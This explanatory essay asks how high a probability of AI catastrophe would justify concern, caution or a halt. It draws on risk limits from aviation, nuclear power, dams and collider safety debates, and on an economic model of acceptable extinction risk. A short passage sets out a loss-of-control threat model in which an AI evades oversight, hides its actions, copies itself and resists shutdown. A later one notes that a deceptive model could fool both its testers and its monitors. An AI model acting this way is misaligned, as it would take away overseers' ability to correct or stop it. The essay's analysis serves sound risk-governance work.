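# How high a probability of AI catastrophe would justify concern, caution or a halt

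## What does a probability threshold for AI catastrophe state?

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability of a particular harm and specifies the response if the probability exceeds that limit. Regulators have long set such limits for nuclear plants, aircraft and ships. Artificial intelligence has become a candidate for one because some of the people who build it think it could kill most or all of humanity, and have begun to estimate the probability. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what their developers intend, put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Other researchers' estimates range from far lower to far higher. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential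 catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Hubinger specified an event and a period for his number, which is more than most people do, but a regulator would need further details to enforce it as a limit.

### How AI could cause mass death

Older software did one job. Developers train today's leading AI models on enormous datasets, and the same model can then write, program, plan and operate a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these general-purpose models at a given time, so the label moves as models improve. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it remains hypothetical. (American official documents now use the word differently. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's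 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explained.)

The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts experts' worries into two groups: people turning a very powerful system into a weapon, and people losing control of one.

Biology is the usual example of misuse, because a pathogen spreads by itself once released. Making one takes skills that few people have, and a model that gives expert laboratory advice to a novice removes part of that barrier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out this kind of help through testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later warning from an international group of experts that frontier models are lowering the expertise an attacker needs as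 they get better at tasks such as pathogen design.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it. The system must be able to evade human oversight, it must tend to use that ability, perhaps because training gave it goals its developers never intended, and people must have deployed it where it can do damage, such as with access to cloud computing or a power grid. Such a system might hide its actions, copy itself to other machines and resist attempts to shut it down. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged the systems of that time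 incapable of causing loss of control. By September 2026, the Axios reporters were citing AI agents that had acted autonomously and maliciously, though on a far smaller scale.

### The five parts

The statement "there is a 10% risk from AI" can't be used as a limit until someone settles which event it refers to, over what period, compared with what, what response it calls for and who decides. Each of these choices changes what the 10% means. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) works through most of them.

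**The event.** Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone. A survey announced by the University of Queensland (2026) also produced a "10%", but for something much smaller. Its experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years, where a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses an intermediate definition, an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Below, "catastrophe" has this meaning unless another is given. The definition greatly affects the estimate. The institute's median expert gave 62% to AI causing, by 2050, an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 5% to a catastrophe by the same date, even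 supposing rapid AI progress. "Existential catastrophe" is looser still, since philosophers have no uniform account of which events count, according to Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

**The period.** *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some meanings of the term, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. The last has no date and is conditional, so a person who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence can give it a high probability and still think catastrophe unlikely overall. Koessler and colleagues note that a shorter period calls for a lower limit, because it contains less of the risk. They suggest twelve months, to suit a company's yearly cycle, but point out that a group using a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, in which case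 its attack would not be counted.

**The comparison.** A threshold can apply to the total probability of a harm or to the risk that some action adds. Terrorists could attempt a biological attack without AI, so for misuse it makes sense to ask how much risk a model adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then the risk with them, and notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Koessler and colleagues would measure the added risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In relative terms, "10% more risk" could mean a rise from 1% to 1.1%.

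The baseline is open to abuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use various baselines. If each company compares its new model with the best one its rivals already sell, every release adds almost no risk by that measure, and the total risk can climb year after year without anyone crossing a limit. Koessler and colleagues worry about a related case, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

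A probability estimate becomes a threshold only when crossing it triggers a response. Koessler and colleagues describe responses ranging from telling the board or the regulator, to running more tests, to refusing to let the work proceed. A 10% threshold that requires a company to notify its regulator is less strict than one that requires it to close its laboratory.

A company that both sets the limit on risk and estimates the risk is judging its own safety. Fixing the limit in advance stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues concede, it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They would rather have regulators set the limits, since the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, went further and argued that nobody should decide what risk is acceptable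 without considering the views of everyone exposed to it. A risk of extinction would require considering the views of people everywhere, since all of them are exposed.

Under a fully specified 10% threshold, a regulator might suspend permission to train more capable models if an independent panel puts the total probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036 above 10%. This rule is hypothetical, and no government has adopted it. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a model reaches a certain level of ability and use that level as a proxy for the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" among the research priorities for biological and chemical security.

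### What kind of number it is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* includes, among its examples of everyday probability claims, a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year, roughly 0.0004. Physicists can measure this frequency by counting the decays in a very large number of atoms. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain is in a slightly weaker position, but can still check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days that got a 30% forecast.

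Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by counting past cases, because we have no set of other civilisations that built superintelligence, and if extinction had already happened here, no one would be left to record it. A probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the catastrophe given what they know. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates the idea with a coin that has already landed but is covered by the tosser's hand. "50% heads" describes the tosser's ignorance, and amounts to a willingness to bet on heads at even odds. By the same reasoning, 10% corresponds to odds of nine to one against. Since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, it may be easier to picture an urn of ten balls, one of them red. Someone at 10% expects the catastrophe exactly as much as they expect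 to draw the red ball at random.

Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having miscounted anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has given a figure of 10% to 20%, and Axios quotes him calling such numbers a wild guess and a gut feeling. But philosophers who treat probability as degree of belief require a rational person's beliefs at least to obey the mathematical rules of probability, as Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* explains. For example, a rational person who gives 10% to extinction within ten years cannot give 5% to extinction within fifty, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

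Because the probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, a threshold for it has to specify whose belief counts, and that choice can determine whether the threshold has been crossed. A limit on a measured frequency can, at least in principle, leave open who does the measuring.

### Years, releases and expected deaths

Converting between periods takes one formula. If the chance of disaster is *p* in each year, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the cumulative risk, the probability that the disaster happens at least once, is

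1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 1% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the cumulative risk is 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's 1% applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. Over a century, the same annual risk gives a cumulative risk of 63%. Conversely, a 10% risk over a decade is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05% a year.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but when the risk is a degree of belief, it often doesn't. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI is harmless and gives the other 10% to the view that it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone each year. They would put the risk for the first year at 1%, as before, but the risk over ten years at only 6.5%, because each year of survival is some evidence that AI is harmless. Anyone who quotes an annual figure should say whether they assume the risk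 stays constant or falls with each year of survival.

Risk accumulates across decisions, as it does across years. Ten model releases that each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe carry about 1% together, and if five companies each make ten such releases, the total is 4.9%. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by deploying one system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. A hundred such decisions would add about 1%. So a limit on the risk per release does not limit the total unless somebody also limits the number of releases or lowers the risk allowed for each one as releases accumulate.

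Expected deaths account for the size of a catastrophe by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.1% risk of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, a 1% risk 82 million, and a 10% risk 820 million. These figures put a small chance of an enormous loss on the same scale as ordinary dangers, but they don't forecast a death toll, because extinction would either kill everyone or not happen. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same calculation to a reduction in risk and estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

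The examples below keep the probability at 10% and change only the event and the period. The yearly figures are based on a constant risk, and the death figures are based on today's population.

| What the 10% refers to | Risk per year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, within one year | 10% | 820 million |
| Everyone dies, within ten years | 1.05% | 820 million |
| Everyone dies, by the end of 2100 | 0.14% | 820 million |
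| More than a tenth of humanity dies, within ten years | 1.05% | more than 82 million |
| More than a million people die, within five years | 2.1% | more than 100,000 |

Measuring harm in expected deaths counts the death of everyone as 8.2 billion separate deaths. Anyone who also counts the future generations who would never be born will think the top three rows understate the harm.

### Concern, caution and a halt

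Responses to the risk of AI catastrophe fall into three broad levels. Concern means studying and monitoring the risk while development carries on as before. This includes paying people to work out how large the risk is, testing models and watching for warning signs. Caution means giving up money or time to reduce the risk, for example by spending on security or safety research, or by delaying a release until a fault is fixed. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, with or without a condition for restarting. Models already in use could keep running.

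*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator, argued that questions about acceptable risk are choices between alternatives, so "there is no single all-purpose number" that expresses what a society will accept. This counts against assigning fixed probabilities to concern, caution and a halt, from low for concern to high for a halt. People accept an option as a whole, including its benefits, drawbacks and risk. A probability that is tolerable when the benefit is great and every alternative is worse can be intolerable when an easy fix is available.

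In the simplest version, a response is worth making if the harm it prevents outweighs its downsides, including any benefits of AI that people lose or have to wait for. The harm prevented is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. The starting probability matters to this comparison only because it limits how large that reduction can be.

Suppose the risk of extinction over the next decade is 10%. A testing rule that delays each new model by three months might reduce it to 8%, saving 164 million lives in expectation. A halt in one country, while developers elsewhere carry on, might reduce it only to 9.9%. That would still save 8.2 million lives in expectation, but the halt would require giving up far more than the testing rule and achieve a twentieth as much. It could even raise the risk if it handed the lead to a less careful developer abroad. A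 halt that every leading developer had to obey might reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, four times the reduction from the testing rule.

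## How much risk do regulators and scientists accept in other fields?

Regulators of older dangerous industries set low numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. The other figures in this table come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compiles official limits from many fields.

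| Activity | Harm | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner (US) | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| Car (international standard) | Hardware fault affecting the brakes on all wheels | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Rocket launch (US) | Harm to the most endangered member of the public | 1 in 1 million per launch |
| Nuclear reactor (US) | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per year |
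| Nuclear reactor (US) | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Nuclear plant (UK) | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Highway bridge (US) | Structural failure | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |

The aviation limit looks 10,000 times stricter than the American limit on a large radioactive release, but most of the difference arises because the first is per flight-hour and the second is per year. An airliner that flew continuously for a year, at exactly one in a billion per hour, would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of a catastrophic failure, which is close to the guideline for a reactor. Applying another industry's limit to AI means applying its unit too, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a flight-hour would be for AI.

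Under the American nuclear safety goal, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' background risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their background risk of dying of cancer. If accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the plant may add 5 deaths per 10 million people a year. Analysts derived the reactor figures in the table from this goal, using American death rates from the 1980s that nobody has updated since.

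The US sets two risk limits for each rocket launch. The risk to any one bystander may not exceed 1 in a million, and the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed 1 in 10,000. A rocket that flies over a city can meet the individual limit and still break the collective one, because the small risks to millions of people add up.

### Three bands of risk

The two British nuclear figures divide risk into three bands. Above 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator must reduce the risk or stop. Below 1 in a million, the regulator won't normally ask for more. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adopting every safety measure except those whose cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk they remove.

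Suppose a plant's most exposed neighbour has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed by it each year. That is under the ceiling, but the operator must still install a cheap backup pump if it would halve the risk. It could refuse a complete rebuild that would lower the risk by only 1%. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams across the western states, applies the ALARP duty at every level of risk, so a dam that meets the numerical guideline still needs the cheap improvements.

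An ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") scheme depends less on an accurate probability than a single limit does. Only its ceiling and floor require an estimate of the total risk. Between them, the operator mostly has to work out how much a given measure would cost and how much risk it would remove. An AI company under an ALARP duty would have to take a cheap precaution, such as better security around its models, whether its total risk was 0.01% or 1%.

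The British ceiling can be compared directly with extinction risk, because extinction would kill the nuclear plant's neighbour along with everyone else. A 10% risk of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the ceiling and 10,000 times the level the regulator considers broadly acceptable. Even a 0.1% risk over a decade comes to 1 in 10,000 a year, which is right at the ceiling. This comparison counts only one person's chance of dying and gives no extra weight to the other 8.2 billion deaths.

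Engineers occasionally find annual risks of several per cent and treat them as emergencies. In 1978 a structural engineer concluded that the Citicorp Center, a new skyscraper in Manhattan, had about a 1 in 16 chance each year of being hit by a storm that could bring it down. Over the next few months, welders reinforced its joints at night while office workers kept using the building by day.

### Curves for large accidents

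For accidents that could kill many people at once, some regulators draw a curve showing how often an accident may happen, depending on how many people it kills. The number of deaths is on one axis and the frequency on the other, and both go up in powers of ten. The Bureau of Reclamation uses such a chart for its dams. Where the curve has a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths per year stays the same. Where the slope is −2, it must be a hundred times rarer. The steeper curve suits a society that would rather have a thousand accidents with one death each than a single accident with a thousand deaths.

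The curves were meant for dams and factories, but it is easy to extend one to the whole population. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, did roughly this in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He began with British guidelines for nuclear waste sites, which he read as ruling out a risk above 1 in a million a year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this to the six billion people then alive gave him a limit of about 10^-15 a year, or one in a million billion, on the risk of killing everyone. The next table repeats the calculation for today's population and adds the steeper slope.

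| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 50 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 1.6 × 10^15 | 1 in 2.7 × 10^24 |

A danger at the slope −1 limit that had been present every year since the Big Bang would have had only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of ever happening.

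I would not set much store by either figure, a reader might fairly say, and there are good reasons for that reaction.

The extension takes the curve to an accident more than a billion times deadlier than the one it started from, and no regulator has ever judged anything in that range. The choice of slope matters little when comparing one dam with another, but here it changes the answer by a factor of more than a billion. The curve also reflects the risk regulators tolerate in return for the benefits of dams and power stations, and extinction risks may come with much larger or much smaller benefits. It leaves out all later generations, and counting them would lower the permitted probability. These problems leave only the general rule that the permitted probability should fall as the number of deaths rises.

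### The atmosphere in 1945

Scientists have occasionally had to decide whether to do something that, as far as anyone knew, might destroy the world. Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. They calculated that at every temperature the hot air would lose more energy as radiation than fusion would release, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

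Kent finds this analysis convincing, but it does mention a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. It recommends further work because its argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis. It gives no figure for the risk.

The figure people quote comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the bomb project. According to Kent, Buck reported that Compton would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives three in a million. But Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives three in 100,000 and calls the story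 apocryphal. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest.

Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The number is therefore poor evidence of the risk, but Kent thinks it is better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, since he apparently never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

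Buck quotes Compton saying that even Nazi rule would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The Manhattan Project had begun out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany's surrender two months before the Trinity test removed the strongest original reason for taking any such risk, although the war with Japan went on.

### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the resulting scare to the physicist Frank Wilczek's attempt to reassure people. Replying to a worry about black holes, he mentioned that a collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A stable, negatively charged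 strangelet would pull in nearby nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported on it.

Brookhaven commissioned a review whose four authors included Wilczek. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that known physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. A strange-matter catastrophe would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, that its stable form have a negative charge, and that a collider be able to make it. They considered each of these unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, the fast nuclei from space. Some 10^28 energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface, and it hasn't turned into strange matter.

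A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used supernovae to set a limit on the risk. If cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets in space, some would end up inside stars and blow them apart, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. From this, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* derived a "safe and stringent upper bound" of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

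Kent noticed that both groups had misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result meant RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But their bound allows a risk of up to 2 in a billion a year, which would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

The first version of the Brookhaven review also overstated how strongly the Moon's survival showed that RHIC was safe. On the review's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made about one on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster at RHIC but is only weak evidence against a 1 in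 10,000 chance. The reviewers had described this evidence as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed the phrase, refined the calculation, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

### Kent's case for a stricter limit

A risk of 2 in 100 million is negligible for one person. Kent compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But multiplied by the six billion people then alive, it comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent asks whether the government would have approved RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, for example through a radiation leak. He is sure it wouldn't have, and guesses that most people would put the acceptable number below ten. If people are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number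 of people, so the government shouldn't have accepted the 2 in 100 million bound either. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent stressed that 120 was not a prediction, because an upper bound is the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the true risk could be zero. He argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high. The revised Brookhaven review relied on the physics arguments instead, which Kent accepted might be defensible. But he objected that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, never sought authorisation again.

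Kent also considered a much looser standard that people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent puts at around one in a billion a year. He rejects this test, though he says many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He argues that no one would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that natural deaths far outnumber them. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since astronomers can look for asteroids and engineers can try to deflect them.

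Kent's own limit of 10^-15 is a million times stricter than the asteroid test. If future generations count, he would tighten it further to 10^-22 a year, roughly assuming that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. He concedes that benefits could justify a looser limit, and that a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives. Whatever the limit, he wants people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and he wants experts with no stake in the experiment to help check it.

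### When the safety argument may be wrong

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived these fears, this time mostly about black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues again relied on cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth, the Sun and denser stars at energies above the LHC's for billions of years without destroying them. They also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate before reaching the detector wall. Physicists published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 at a conference.

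No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had already observed that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the error could end the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the problem into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

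P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Take a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

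A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on them. In 1954, the nuclear physicists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded fifteen megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

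The RHIC safety case also had a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Everyone who approved the experiment missed this, and Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it only in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below 10^-12 a year, so the flaw turned out not to matter.

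A flaw in a report that gives a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. When the estimate is one in a billion, however, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues also argue that their formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they reply, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the report's one in a billion to about one in ten million.

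A second, independent argument helps a great deal, because both would have to be flawed for the safety case to fail. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for offering several. Giddings and Mangano argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate; that if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones on Earth; and that if they did neither, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case for the LHC was incomplete. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for being that confident.

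The formula matters for a company that reports a very low risk from AI, but makes hardly any difference to someone who puts the risk at 10%. Suppose a developer calculates that its new model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 1%, and making the original calculation more precise would barely change it. By the same logic, nobody could ever show that an AI system met Kent's limit of 10^-15. Even if the argument for the system's safety had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be less than one in a billion.

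### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tegmark, an MIT physicist who now works on AI, has called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper he co-wrote, defines this as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. The constant corresponds only to Compton's estimate. Compton, at least in Buck's account, also had a limit to compare his estimate with.

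The probability of an AI catastrophe would also be much harder to calculate than that of an aircraft failure. Testing an airliner for a billion hours would take 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for their safeguards, and the safeguards may not be independent. A model that has learned to deceive the people who test it might deceive an automated monitor in the same way.

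Physicists could judge colliders safe however strange the feared particles were, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions on the Moon many times and the Moon had survived. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence. The outcome of building it also depends on what developers, governments and criminals decide to do, whereas whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere depended only on physics.

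These differences came up when the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD gathered experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's summary, participants warned that frontier AI keeps changing, has little record of past incidents, and is too general-purpose for anyone to list all the ways it might cause harm. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That reply is partly right, because regulators can choose a limit for AI before they know how to measure the risk precisely, but they can't yet enforce it as they would for an aircraft.

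*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives another reason not to wait for good data. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had warned NASA against launching. They relied on their expert judgement of the hardware, without a large set of trials. The paper argues that this is normal in risk management, and that people have to work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is itself a choice. It also considers the objection that anyone could then block any project by imagining a big enough disaster, however unlikely. It answers that, whatever the objection's general merits, the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

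The strongest reason for a stricter limit on AI risk is that nobody would be left to correct the limit after an extinction. Aviation became as safe as it is partly because people worked out what had caused each crash and changed the next aircraft. If a regulator sets a dam limit too loosely, a flood will eventually reveal the mistake. Developers can learn from small AI accidents in the same way, provided that the larger failures resemble the smaller ones.

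## How much risk of extinction would the benefits of AI justify?

The risk limits for dams, reactors and airliners reflect the benefits people get from them, and AI might bring much larger benefits. If it made everyone several times richer or cured most diseases, people might reasonably accept more danger in return, and economists have standard tools for working out how much more. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, applied those tools to the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), asking when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

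Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. US growth has averaged about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and he chose the higher figure to be generous about AI's benefits. Even so, the acceptable risk of extinction in his results ranges from one in three to zero, depending mostly on how much people would value being far richer than they are now.

### The value of a year of life

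Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will spend to prevent one expected death. In US policy it is about $10 million. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left, each year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

This ratio rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying. In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones remarked that we do not need a fourth flat-screen TV. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year is as good as going from $4 million to $8 million. If it is 2, each doubling adds half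 as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Someone with high risk aversion won't risk what they already have for a chance of getting much more.

Suppose a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth 6 units of wellbeing. With a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption to $80,000 raises that to 6.5 units, and doubling it again to $160,000 raises it to 6.75. No amount of money can raise it above 7, only a sixth more than the average American has today. With a risk aversion of 1, there is no ceiling, and each doubling adds 0.7 units.

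### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, society decides how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and lives at whatever standard of living it has reached. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the danger as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth gain.

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, starts at 6. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises, and when it reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and society should stop.

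With a risk aversion of 1, the value of a year of life rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. Jones points out that American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870, so this would be an enormous gain. At 10% growth a year, it would take 40 years, by which time the cumulative risk of extinction would be 33%.

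If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain. A society with any level of risk aversion should then never switch the AI on. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up" and says any honest range of uncertainty includes both.

The next table applies his rule to two more annual risks. The accepted risk falls steadily as the annual risk rises, and reaches zero when the annual risk is about 1.7%.

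| Annual risk | Years the AI runs (risk aversion 1) | Growth in consumption (risk aversion 1) | Total risk accepted (risk aversion 1) | Total risk accepted (risk aversion 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million-fold | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 1.9-fold | 9.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | none | 0% | 0% |

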